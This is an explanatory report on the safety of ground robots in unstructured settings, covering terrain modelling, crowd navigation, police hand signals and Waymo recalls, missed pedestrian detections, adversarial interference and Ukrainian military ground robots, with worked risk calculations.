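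They replaced it with a rule about energy. The buggy tips over if its centre of gravity rises past the point directly above the wheels on one side. Given the buggy's dimensions, that is a rise of about 26 cm, which takes roughly 2,400 joules. At 5 metres per second the buggy has about 12,000 joules of kinetic energy, so a bump could tip it by turning just a fifth of that into sideways roll. The new planner simulates the body, the suspension and each wheel's contact with the ground. It avoids paths where the buggy would reach the tipping energy, but lets a wheel leave the ground briefly, which happens often on ruts and is usually harmless.

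The researchers tested the new planner against one that used the flat-ground model. Each planner drove the buggy 24 times up a hill and along a rough ridge in Michigan, at 4 to 5.5 metres per second, with a safety driver aboard. The flat-ground planner failed once, when the buggy slid left after the ridge, missed a banked turn and headed for some trees before the driver took over. The buggy did not roll over. The new planner did not fail in any of its runs.

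One failure against none is very weak evidence that either planner is better, because if they were equally good, a single failure would be just as likely to happen to either. Even a planner that failed on 10% of runs would have about an 8% chance of completing 24 runs without a failure.

The 9,900 simulated runs, at 5 to 10 metres per second, are more informative. Wherever the rollover rates clearly differed, the robot rolled over less often with the new planner. The new planner also succeeded more often in 52% of the test conditions and less often in 8%. Near the top speed, both planners usually failed.

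In all of these tests, the planners had information that a robot would lack on unfamiliar ground. They used a three-dimensional map made from drone photographs, and satellite positioning located the real buggy to within about 4 cm. The results therefore show how much a better model of the vehicle helps when the shape of the ground is already known. They are much weaker evidence of how much it would help in mud, because both planners treated the ground as rigid.

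### Estimating traversability

Most robots have to estimate traversability as they drive. They can do this using rules about the shape of the ground, a network trained on labelled examples, or their own driving experience.

Rules that judge terrain by its shape miss hazards such as mud and can classify tall grass as a wall. They also depend on thresholds that people choose. Thakker and colleagues had their medium-range map ignore rocks smaller than about 30 cm, because measurement errors could produce false rocks of that size. But rules tend to fail in similar ways in different places, which makes their errors easier to plan around.

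*RoadRunner* (Frey, Patel and colleagues, 2024) compares a learned network with hand-set rules. The researchers' off-road vehicle already had software that used hand-set rules to estimate risk from camera and lidar data. After each drive, they reran it on the whole recording. By then the vehicle had seen most of the distant ground up close, so the new estimates were better. They trained a network to predict these later estimates from what the vehicle had seen at each point in the drive, so no one had to label anything.

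The table shows how much of the hazardous ground each system detected:

| | Hand-set rules | Learned network |
|---|---|---|
| Training recordings | 29% | 90% |
| Last fifth of the same drives | 31% | 36% |
| New place in the same region | 32% | 30% |

The network's large advantage over the rules nearly disappeared by the end of the drives it had trained on, and in the new place it did slightly worse than the rules. The rules performed about equally well everywhere. All the percentages outside the training recordings are low, partly because they cover a square 100 metres across, including distant and hidden ground.

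The network was better in other ways. In the new place, 41% of its hazard warnings were correct, compared with 22% for the rules. It also produced an estimate in 140 milliseconds instead of 500, so a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second would travel about 3 metres in that time instead of 10.

The network trained on less than 9 km of driving, and a larger dataset would probably narrow the gap. But more data labelled the same way would still contain the mistakes the labelling software makes even at close range. If the software wrongly rates a patch of mud as safe after the robot drives past it, the network learns that such mud is safe.

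Newer networks lose less accuracy in unfamiliar scenes, at least on some tests. *OT-Drive* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that marks the drivable part of an image. The network estimates the weather, time of day and road type, and uses a pretrained language model's representation of that combination to help identify the drivable area. Training on snow and on gravel roads separately should therefore help it with snowy gravel roads.

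The score measures how well the area a network marks overlaps with the area people marked, and 100 is a perfect match. On unseen scenes from a Chinese off-road dataset, an earlier network's score fell by 23.8 points, from 92.3 to 68.4, while OT-Drive's fell by only 0.26 points, to 95.2.

This is a large improvement, but the two "unseen" scenes were only new combinations of familiar weather, light and road types. A track that has just washed away may not fit any such combination. On a larger dataset with four unseen scenes, the same earlier network lost only 2.5 points and OT-Drive lost 1.0, so the size of the loss evidently depends a lot on which scenes are in the test. Even a perfect score would mean only that the network agreed with people looking at pictures, who cannot see how soft the ground is either.

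Min, Mei and colleagues (2025) present the larger dataset in *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving*. It has 57,808 frames, and they describe it as the largest made for off-road driving. Only 2% of the frames show mud and 8% show snow. They recorded it from a Mazda 6, an ordinary road car, so it probably contains little of the ground where a vehicle is most likely to get stuck.

A robot can partly avoid this problem by learning from its own driving. It can record where it slipped, shook, used extra power or moved more slowly than commanded, and link those places to how they looked beforehand. DSIAC describes a method that combines three cost maps for a four-legged robot. One gives the usual difficulty of each type of terrain, another adjusts this for the robot's recent experience, and the third extends what the legs currently sense to the ground just ahead. When the camera image is dark or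 blurred, the method relies more on data from the legs.

A robot that learns from its own driving measures how the ground affects it, which neither a picture nor a hand-set rule does. But a careful robot rarely drives over bad ground, so it has few examples to learn from. The method also assumes that the next few metres resemble the last few, which is usually true in a uniform field but not at the edge of a bog.

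### Dust, rain and lost position

Bad weather can affect the ground and the sensors at the same time. Suppose a vehicle detects obstacles 30 metres away on dry ground, with *μ* = 0.7 and the same half-second delay. It can stop in time from about 17 metres per second. If heavy rain lowers *μ* to 0.2 and halves the detection range, the highest safe speed drops below 7 metres per second. The loss of grip alone would reduce it to about 10, and the shorter range alone to about 11.

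Different sensors fail in different conditions, so developers usually combine several, but adding a sensor doesn't help in every condition. Frey and colleagues note that dust, fog and rain can all degrade lidar. Zhao and colleagues found that earlier networks that combined images with surface shape did well at night but struggled on snow, while a camera-only network did the reverse.

Losing the satellite signal is more serious on rough ground because the usual substitute, counting wheel rotations, is least accurate where the wheels slip. In the underground tests, Thakker and colleagues ran several position estimates at once, based on lidar, ordinary cameras, thermal cameras and the wheels or legs. The software switched to whichever estimate seemed most reliable. To map the closest obstacles, it used only scans from the last second, so older position errors could not distort the map. But this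 meant the robot could overlook an obstacle in a blind spot between its sensors.

A robot with a prepared map still needs an accurate estimate of its position. Min and colleagues treat poor positioning as normal off the road. In one of their tests, they add errors to the route given to the software, which must still find a drivable path.

### Adapting to changing ground

Since developers cannot measure every surface beforehand, a robot could update its model of the ground as it drives. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VertiAdaptor*, trained a set of 24 functions in simulation that each predict how a small vehicle will move, given the command and the ground beneath it. The model's prediction is a weighted sum:

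*change in position* = *α*<sub>1</sub>*G*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub>*G*<sub>2</sub> + … + *α*<sub>24</sub>*G*<sub>24</sub>

On new ground, the software keeps the functions *G* fixed and recalculates only the weights *α* to best fit a sample of recent driving. This took about 0.3 seconds, while retraining the last layer of an ordinary network took about 41 seconds. A vehicle moving at 3 metres per second would travel more than 120 metres in that time.

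The method also improved predictions for a real one-tenth-scale vehicle driving on rocks. After adapting on 28 seconds of driving, it predicted the vehicle's movement over the remaining 42 seconds better than a standard adaptation method did, especially sideways movement. This test used recorded data, so it does not show whether the vehicle would have driven better.

In simulation, the researchers did let the model guide the vehicle. They compared adapting once for each new environment with adapting every five seconds, and counted the successful runs:

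| Terrain | Adapted once | Adapted every 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Low relief | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Medium relief | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| High relief | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Frequent updates seem to have hurt performance on the harder terrain. Xu and colleagues explain that the updated weights fitted the ground the vehicle had just left. If it drove from rock onto sand, it would at first predict its movement on the sand with weights chosen for rock. This explanation is plausible, though some of the difference may be due to chance because there were only five runs per condition.

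The comparison also somewhat favored the version that adapted once over the one that updated frequently. The version that adapted once used data sampled from the entire new environment, including ground the vehicle would reach only later. A robot new to an area would have to drive around and collect that data before it could adapt in the same way.

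## People, animals and other vehicles around the robot

Unlike terrain such as mud, pedestrians can react to an approaching robot. They may speed up, step aside, wave the robot on or stand in front of it to see what happens. To predict what a pedestrian will do, the software has to predict how they will respond to the robot's next move, which the pedestrian is also trying to guess.

Animals also respond, but without any road customs, and the way they move can break assumptions in the perception software. In 2017 Volvo's engineers found that kangaroos confused an animal detector they were testing in Australia. The detector judged distance partly by where an animal met the ground, and a hopping kangaroo is often in the air. If the camera is at height *H* and the animal's feet are at height *z*, the line of sight past the feet reaches the ground at

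*R*′ = *R* × *H* / (*H* − *z*)

where *R* is the true distance. With a camera 1.5 metres up, a kangaroo 30 metres away and half a metre off the ground appears to be 45 metres away, and on landing it appears to jump 15 metres closer.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot in a crowd can stop and stay stopped where a person would get through. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause analysed in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010).

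A conventional planner first predicts where each person will walk, as if the robot were not there, and then looks for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. One difficulty is that the predictions get less precise the further ahead the planner predicts. Suppose the error in a person's predicted sideways position has a standard deviation of 30 cm for each second ahead. At three seconds, the zone that contains the person 95% of the time is about 3.5 metres wide, so the zone for a single pedestrian nearly fills a four-metre corridor.

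Trautman and Krause argued that predicting people more accurately would not solve the problem. Suppose four people, each 50 cm wide and evenly spaced, walk abreast towards the robot down the same corridor, leaving five gaps of 40 cm. The robot is 60 cm wide. Even with exact predictions of where all four would walk if the robot were not there, the software would find every path blocked. A human pedestrian would have little trouble, because the two nearest people would each move over by about 15 cm.

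Trautman and Krause therefore had the software predict everyone's paths together, including the robot's. Their model starts with a separate prediction *p*(*f*) for each path *f* and multiplies them by an interaction term *ψ*:

*p*(*f*<sub>R</sub>, *f*<sub>1</sub>, …, *f*<sub>*n*</sub>) ∝ *ψ* × *p*(*f*<sub>R</sub>) *p*(*f*<sub>1</sub>) … *p*(*f*<sub>*n*</sub>)

The term *ψ* is a product with one factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

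1 − *α* exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two walkers, *h* sets how much room people like to keep, and *α* is a number just below 1. If *h* is 30 cm and *α* is 0.99, two walkers in the same spot contribute a factor of 0.01, and two who are 60 cm apart contribute 0.87. The factor therefore makes collisions very improbable and paths on which people make room for one another likely. The planner finds the most probable combination of paths and follows the robot's part of it.

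The model was tested on recordings of pedestrians outside a building, with the planner given a real person's start and destination. The planner's paths were about as good as the person's, or better. But the recorded pedestrians could not react to a robot. They had made room for the person it replaced, so the test could not show whether people would also make room for a robot.

In a later experiment, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015) ran a robot among people in a university cafeteria about 500 times (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). At close to 0.8 people per square metre, their best cooperative planner, which expects people to react to the robot, did about as well as human operators steering by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. This is fairly strong evidence that a robot gains by expecting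 people to react, at least in a cafeteria where they can see it approaching.

The cooperative planner's weakness is that it relies on movements the robot does not control. If the robot heads for a 40 cm gap because the two people beside it will probably move, it practically forces them to. Someone looking at a phone may not notice, and someone on crutches may not be able to step aside in time. The problem can be hard to see in the robot's records, because a pedestrian who jumped out of the way looks much like one who willingly made room. A careful planner would move slowly towards the gap and check that it is opening. If the people are standing still 5 metres ahead, and the robot travels at 1 metre per second and needs 0.8 seconds to stop, it has a little over 4 seconds to check before it must brake. If they are walking towards it at the same speed, it has less than 2 seconds.

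Newer planners try to represent people's reactions explicitly. In *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) put one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem predicts how each person would respond to any path the robot considers, and the outer problem selects the robot's best path given those responses. Their robot covered nearly 7 km in two hours, indoors and outdoors, in places it had not visited before. It averaged almost 1 metre per second, so it can't have spent much of the time frozen, though they describe their analysis as preliminary.

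Another approach is to follow people who are already going the right way. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning picks a point behind a suitable group, and a conventional planner steers the robot towards it. The robot froze less often in tests with both replayed pedestrians and simulated ones that reacted to it. The system also worked in a museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka without retraining. The group clears the way for the robot, but this approach presumably helps less when nobody is going where the robot needs to go.

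The robot could also avoid the crowd. *Safe mobility support system using crowd mapping and avoidance route planning* (2026) points out that most research assumes the robot has to go through. Its system uses a vision-language model to judge whether a place is crowded, which depends on the width of the passage as well as the number of people, and marks crowded places on the map so that the planner can route around them. This seems the safest choice if the robot's task is not urgent and there is another route.

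### Hand signals and traffic breaks

No one is in charge of a crowd in a corridor, but on roads a police officer can suspend the usual rules with a gesture. The robot then has to recognise both the gesture and the officer's authority to make it.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, because they could mishandle an officer's hand signals. According to the recall notice, as reported in the Chinese news outlet 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), a car could obey a signal to stop but then enter the junction without permission. The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily obstructed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Presumably something blocked the car's view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on November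 6, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

A rule to stop *while* an officer is signalling could produce this behaviour, though the software may work differently. When a bus passes between the officer and the car, the car can no longer detect the signal, so the rule no longer applies. A human driver would understand that the order still stands. A rule to stay stopped *until* an officer signals the car to go would fix this, but the car could then wait indefinitely if it missed the second signal or the officer left. The rule would therefore also need a way to judge when the officer has stopped directing traffic. The school-bus recall involved a similar sequence, in which cars stopped correctly and then moved off too soon.

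An earlier crash in Austin shows that a car can go wrong without disobeying any signal addressed to it. According to a May 2026 report published by NHTSA (2026), a Waymo car stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear and drove in. It collided with a car that an officer had directed into the junction from the side. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. The Waymo car seems to have treated the junction as an ordinary stop, where a gap in traffic means it is safe to go, although a gap may only mean that the officer is about to send someone else. The report classes the drive as within the operational design domain, so Waymo could not treat police direction as something its cars were never meant to handle. The report does not establish whether this collision led to the recall.

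A traffic break is more improvised than the signals of an officer on foot at a junction, which a driving manual describes. California Highway Patrol officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding traffic behind them while someone clears the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by the first one after moving to the state, but slowing down and staying behind the patrol car anyway. Hogan did so without knowing of a rule, having seen that a police car with its lights on was swerving for a reason.

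In early November 2026, officers were holding traffic on Interstate 280 near San Francisco while others removed debris. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a Waymo car reached the front of the stopped traffic, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved to close the gap, and the car eventually moved back into line. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that the car briefly drove on the shoulder. The highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. Potter dates the incident to November 6, while Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, dates it to November 10.

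Nobody was hurt, but the people clearing the debris were relying on the road being empty. After this incident and several drives into construction zones, California ordered Waymo to stay off the state's freeways.

The cause is uncertain. On the day Waymo filed the hand-signal recall, it filed another for closed freeway lanes, attributing the problem to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" such lanes, as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. This could explain why cars drove past cones, but it explains the traffic break less well, because the car's hesitation suggests it had detected the patrol cars. An earlier filing about construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives a second possible cause, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Similar prioritization might lead a car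 to treat stopped traffic as an obstacle to drive around, but this is a guess.

The person waving at a car may not be an officer. If the car obeyed only people in uniform, it would ignore a road worker or a bystander directing traffic at a crash, but if it obeyed everyone, a prankster could send it through a red light. It could reasonably require less evidence to obey a "stop" signal than a "go" signal, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm, but people could then easily hold it up on purpose.

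### People the detector may miss

A robot can respond to a person's gestures only if it has detected the person. Most detectors are trained on pictures of city streets, where people are usually upright and on a pavement or a crossing. On a farm, a worker may be kneeling between two rows, up a ladder in a tree, or lying under a trailer to fix it.

Some of these postures keep a person out of the sensor's view, so the software receives no data about them. The weeding rover's lidar beam, which misses a low branch, could also pass over a worker bent low over the plants.

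In other cases the camera records the person but the detector misses them. For *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2018), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues drove a tractor and a pickup truck through apple and orange orchards and collected 76,000 labelled images of people, many of them partly behind leaves or in unusual poses. They tested three leading detectors from research on city streets and found that success on urban images did not carry over directly to the orchards. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, so the 2018 error rates are a poor guide to a new machine. But orchards still differ from city streets, and a good score on city pedestrians is weak evidence that a detector will find a kneeling fruit picker.

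Errors of this kind are also more likely to repeat from one image to the next than an average score suggests. If a detector found people in 95% of images and its misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in five images in a row would be 0.05<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 3 million. But if it misses a worker because the worker is crouching, it will probably miss them in the next image too, and taking more pictures won't help much until they stand up or the robot gets closer.

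A robot can avoid some of these misses if it does not have to recognise people. The rover's camera alarm could respond to a crouching worker as well as to a branch. This approach causes more false alarms, and a worker in green clothing who is mostly under the leaves might still look enough like rapeseed to be missed.

Mines often use tags instead. A 2015 US regulation requires the machines that cut coal underground to stop before they touch a miner. These machines typically generate a magnetic field, and a tag worn by the miner measures the field's strength to work out how close the machine is. This works in the dark, through dust and whatever the miner's posture. It depends on everyone wearing a working tag, which a mine can enforce at the entrance much more easily than a farmer can at the edge of a field with a public footpath.

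### Delivery robots on the pavement

Delivery robots move at about walking pace and weigh far less than a car, so a collision is less likely to kill anyone. They can still put people in danger by blocking their way. In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, described crossing a busy road in Pittsburgh. A delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to leave the road, and the lights were about to change. She forced her way past it onto the pavement.

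The robot was probably following a sensible rule, which was to wait at the kerb until it could cross. The rule works for pedestrians who can step up anywhere, but wheelchair users need the ramp. If a ramp is 1.2 metres wide, a 55 cm robot waiting in the middle leaves about 33 cm on each side. At one edge it leaves 65 cm, roughly the width of a wheelchair. The robot could have located every object accurately and still have trapped her, because its software also needed to represent what the ramp was for. A rule against waiting on ramps would fix this case, but the robot would then need somewhere else to wait.

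Robots may also mispredict how disabled people move. Jutta Treviranus, who directs a research centre for inclusive design in Toronto, tested learned models for driverless cars with footage of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models would have driven into her. Developers then trained the models on more examples of wheelchairs, but when Treviranus tested them again, they gave the same result with greater confidence. She suspected that the models had learned that wheelchairs move the way they face. This is an anecdote about unnamed models, but her explanation is plausible, because adding typical examples of a group can make a model more certain about untypical members.

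Stopping is usually the safe response for a robot, but it is dangerous on a rail crossing. In the United States, warning lights must normally start at least 20 seconds before a train arrives. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second can clear a 12-metre crossing in 8 seconds if it keeps moving. If a small wheel drops into the groove beside the rail, or the robot loses its data connection and stops as a precaution, it no longer has enough time to clear the crossing, and the train almost certainly cannot stop before reaching it. In January 2026 a passenger train in Miami destroyed a delivery robot that had stopped on the tracks. A robot should therefore check that the far side is clear before it starts across, as a driver should, and a stop between the rails should not count as reaching safety.

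### Interference and deception

Some people get in the robot's way deliberately. In a Japanese shopping centre, children blocked a robot's path, and some hit it. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes how the robot was programmed to estimate the risk of abuse from the number and height of the people nearby. When the risk was high, it headed towards taller people, who were probably adults. This shortened the abuse, but people in some places may not want a robot to approach them for protection.

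People may exploit a cautious robot even if they don't want to cause trouble. Someone who steps in front of an ordinary car saves time but risks that the driver won't stop. If everyone knows that driverless cars always stop, that risk almost disappears. Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to model this in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) and concluded that pedestrians could cross with little fear and that the cars might become slow in busy areas. His argument assumes that people trust the cars completely, which would be unwise because no car can stop instantly. In 2023, activists in San Francisco exploited the same caution to disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

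Deliberate interference changes how engineers have to calculate risk. For ordinary conditions they can weight the harm in each situation *x* by how often it occurs:

*risk* = Σ *p*(*x*) × *harm*(*x*)

If an arrangement of objects that makes a robot fail occurs naturally once in ten million trips, it adds almost nothing to the expected harm. But an opponent who discovers it can set it up every day. The relevant quantity is then closer to the greatest harm among all the situations that the opponent can find and has the means to create.

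This problem is most serious for military ground vehicles, because opponents can hide, use decoys, obscure the sensors with smoke, jam satellite positioning and adapt when they notice what works. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a test in which engineers spent several days training a detector on US Marines walking around, then asked eight Marines to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, and they needed no technical knowledge to find the detector's weakness. It was a prototype with very narrow training data, and a better one would surely catch a moving box, but its developers would still have to guess what people will try next.

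### Robots reacting to robots

Two robots that meet head-on may both swerve to the same side, see that the way ahead is now clear, and both swerve back. They can repeat this for some time if each plans as though the other will keep going straight. A common remedy is to have each robot make half of the avoiding movement and assume that the other will make the rest. This works well between two robots that follow the same rule, but the assumption fails with a person who makes none of the movement or all of it.

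Robots running identical software may make the same choice at the same moment and get in each other's way. If two cars reach a narrow gap together and each waits two seconds before trying to go, both start, notice each other, stop and wait two seconds again. Random waiting times can break the tie. If each car picks one of four waiting times at random, they clash with probability 1/4, and three times in a row with probability 1/64.

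Robots can also trigger one another's safety features. Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed towards them at low speed, which is sensible on a street. In the summer of 2024 the company began parking many of its cars in one San Francisco lot, where they manoeuvred around each other at night and woke the neighbours with their horns. Waymo could fix this with an update because it owned every car in the lot. Such problems are harder to fix when the robots belong to competing companies, since neither can change the other's software and may not be able to find out what it will do.

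## Does unstructured ground raise the risk?

A robot on a muddy farm track shared with walkers seems more likely to hurt someone than the same robot in a warehouse. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Unstructured ground produces new kinds of situation at a higher rate.
2. Facts that matter for safety stay hidden until late.
3. People are near enough for a mistake to hurt them.
4. Stopping, a ground robot's usual refuge, is not always safe.

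A new situation is dangerous because the robot may have no good response to it. The robot can usually stop instead, but this fails if it detects the danger too late or if it is in a bad place to stop. For anyone to get hurt, there must also be a person within reach. The premises therefore combine roughly like this:

*harmful events per hour* ≤ *N* × *P*(a person is near and stopping fails)

Here *N* is the number of new kinds of situation the robot meets per hour. The formula covers only harm from new situations, and it gives an upper limit because the robot may respond well to them.

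Suppose a person is near in 5% of new situations and stopping fails in 10%. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in 0.5% of new situations. But a flood can strand people, hide the road and make stopping dangerous at once. If stopping failed every time a person was near, they would coincide in 5%, and the limit would be ten times as high.

### Counting new kinds of situation

Nobody can count kinds of situation that have not happened yet, so the claim about novelty may look untestable. Simple frequencies don't help because, as Gale and Sampson point out, they give every kind missing from the sample a probability of zero. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a better estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

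*P*(the next event is of an unseen kind) ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

Here *n* is the number of events so far and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Suppose an engineer logs 2,000 anomalies on a farm robot, and 300 of them are of kinds that appear only once in the log. The chance that the next anomaly is of a new kind is about 300 / 2,000, or 15%.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives an intuitive explanation of why this works. If we remove each entry from the log in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other 1,999, we find no match for 300 of them, so 15% of the anomalies would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. The next anomaly will be compared with 2,000 entries instead of 1,999, so its chance of being new is almost the same. The estimate is also fairly precise. According to *Minimax Risk for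 Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its mean squared error is at most about 0.62 / *n*, which for 2,000 anomalies means a typical error of no more than 1.8 percentage points.

The rate of new kinds of anomaly also depends on how often anomalies occur. If the farm robot meets an anomaly every 10 hours, it meets a new kind about every 67 hours. If a warehouse robot meets one every 100 hours, and only 20 of its 2,000 anomalies are one of a kind, it meets a new kind every 10,000 hours. These figures are invented, but a company with robots in both places could do the same calculation with its own logs.

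The share of anomalies that are of a new kind falls with experience, but how fast it falls depends on how varied the place is. If the number of kinds grows with the square root of the number of anomalies, the share halves when the number of anomalies quadruples. If the number of kinds grows with the power 0.8, halving the share takes 32 times as many anomalies, such as 64,000 instead of 2,000.

One could object that the result depends on how finely the engineer sorts the log. A flood could have its own category or fall under "something in the road", which covers almost everything. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found that the share of situations with too few examples rose as the categories became finer. They sorted recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities, then subdivided these by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement into 44 and then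 78 states. With even finer categories, about 95% of situations fell into states with fewer than five examples.

Waymo's freeway recalls are ambiguous in the same way. Before the earlier recall, cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. An engineer could log this and the later problem with closed freeway lanes as one kind of situation or two.

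An engineer can reasonably treat two anomalies as the same kind if the same response would be safe in both. Comparisons between places are then fair as long as the engineer applies the same test everywhere. The estimate also assumes that events are independent and conditions don't change, which is harder to fix. One storm can cause 40 similar anomalies in a day, making the log look more repetitive than the work is, and a log from a dry summer is a poor basis for predicting winter anomalies. Many new situations are also harmless, so Pal and colleagues propose a version of the estimate that weights each state by the harm a mistake would do there.

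Little direct evidence exists about the rates themselves. Sood (2026), in *Simulation Didn't Teach us This*, draws on eight years of data from the farm-robot maker Burro and mentions sensor interference and changing greenhouses among the conditions that no simulation predicted. But a greenhouse is more orderly than most outdoor ground, and a street full of people may well produce more new situations than an empty field. It is plausible that unstructured ground raises the risk when two places differ only in how structured they are, but places usually differ in other ways too.

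### Hidden facts

A robot may not detect a ditch until it is close, and mud can look like firm soil. A robot that always drives slowly enough to stop within the ground it has checked should not fall into a ditch that its sensors can detect from nearby.

Driving slowly does not help with hazards that the robot can detect only by touching them, such as soft ground under a dry crust or a buried mine. It can also create new risks. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a Ukrainian ground robot that took 12 hours in March 2026 to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 km away, an average of 2 km/h over the round trip. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact with its operators, but the soldier survived.

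City streets hide things too, such as a child behind a parked van, but their structure helps a robot infer what its sensors can't detect. A car in a marked lane can usually rely on the road to bear its weight and on drivers in the side street to stop at a red light. A robot on unstructured ground can make fewer assumptions like these. During a flood or a road closure, the usual assumptions about streets may be wrong, and relying on them can be worse than having none.

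### People within reach

Much unstructured ground is nearly empty, which is a serious objection to the argument that it raises the risk. A driverless tractor may work all day without anyone coming near it, while a driverless taxi may pass hundreds of people an hour.

But the risk also depends on how well the robot handles each encounter. Suppose a taxi passes 500 people an hour and has a 1 in 100 million chance of injuring each of them. It injures someone once every 200,000 hours on average. A tractor that meets one person every 10 hours, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring them, does so once every 100,000 hours. The tractor is twice as likely to injure someone in any given hour, despite meeting 5,000 times fewer people. These numbers are again invented, but a tractor could plausibly do much worse per encounter, since farm workers may be crouching among leaves and its developers have fewer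 examples to train on.

A robot can also work among many people and injure few of them. Waymo counts 7 crashes with pedestrian injuries in 271.3 million driverless miles, mostly in busy cities, or about one per 39 million miles. It would expect 93 such crashes from human drivers over the same distance.

### When stopping fails

Stopping is a ground robot's best response to most faults in most places, because it removes the robot's kinetic energy and gives people time to help. The premise requires only that some exceptions exist, such as rail crossings and slippery descents.

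These exceptions may be a small share of all stops but a large share of those made in unforeseen conditions. A robot that halts because the road has flooded or a fire is spreading through the stubble is more likely to be in a place it should leave than one that halts for a moth. Developers who judge the safety of stopping from everyday stops, which usually happen somewhere safe, will therefore tend to be too optimistic about unforeseen conditions.

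### Where the premises hold

The table gives a rough judgement of how far each premise applies in different settings.

| Setting | New situations | Hidden facts | People within reach | Stopping unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner at cruising height | Rare | Few | On board | Always |
| Ship on the open sea | Rare | Some | On board | Sometimes |
| Fenced mine | Some | Some | Few, and tracked | Rarely |
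| Farm field | Some | Many | Few, but untracked | Rarely |
| City street, normal day | Some | Some | Many | Rarely |
| City street in a flood | Many | Many | Many | Often |
| War zone | Many | Many | Varies | Often |

The lack of a safe stop does not by itself make a setting dangerous, because a vehicle with enough space around it has time to react. An airliner cannot stop in the air because its wings hold it up only while it moves, and a large ship may need several kilometres to stop and will then drift, but both usually have plenty of space. Two ships that approach head-on at 15 knots each and detect each other 6 nautical miles apart have 12 minutes to react, while two cars that approach at 10 metres per second each and detect each other at 60 metres have 3 seconds. The lack of a safe stop becomes a bigger problem near a runway or in a crowded harbour, where there is less space.

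Driverless trucks have worked for well over a decade in open-pit mines, where the ground is rough but there are few strangers. The mine's owner decides who may enter the trucks' area, tracks the other vehicles there and maintains the haul roads. If a truck stops unnecessarily, the main effect is usually some lost production. This suggests that rough ground is manageable if someone controls who is on it, and that sharing the ground causes more of the danger than the roughness does. However, mines don't fully separate the two factors, because an owner who controls access to a road can also smooth it.

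Farms lack much of that control. A farmer can map a field, but cannot easily keep track of everyone who crosses it. Stopping is usually safe there, so the main danger is that the robot will detect a person too late or not at all.

A flood can change which row of the table a city street belongs in, because it leaves the street much less structured while people are still there. By this reasoning, a flooded street is more dangerous for a robot than a muddy field, even though the field is always unstructured.

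### Ground robots in Ukraine

War zones come closest to satisfying all four premises, and Ukraine has more experience using ground robots in war than almost anyone. Its robots had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions by August 20, 2026, according to Bidochko. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) reports 31,398 missions in October alone, or about 1,000 a day. Most of this work is transport. In one brigade, about 19 of every 20 robot tasks involve carrying supplies or evacuating people.

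In some conditions, Ukraine's ground robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five because of Russian drones and rough terrain, a Ukrainian officer said, according to the Lowy Institute. Ukraine lost six robots trying to rescue a soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions, before a seventh completed the 64 km mission. Russian drones defeated 28 armed robots that Ukraine sent towards Russian lines without any soldiers, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

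Euromaidan Press quotes the commander of a ground-robot unit as saying that many models do well in trials and then fail on their first real mission. The commander blamed mud, unpredictable terrain and longer routes, but also overheating electronics and weak components, so only some of these failures are due to the ground.

All this is weak evidence about autonomous software. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), human operators still control most such robots remotely, and the robots' autonomous functions tend to cover specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. Deliberate attacks, which would also be dangerous on a paved road, cause many of the losses.

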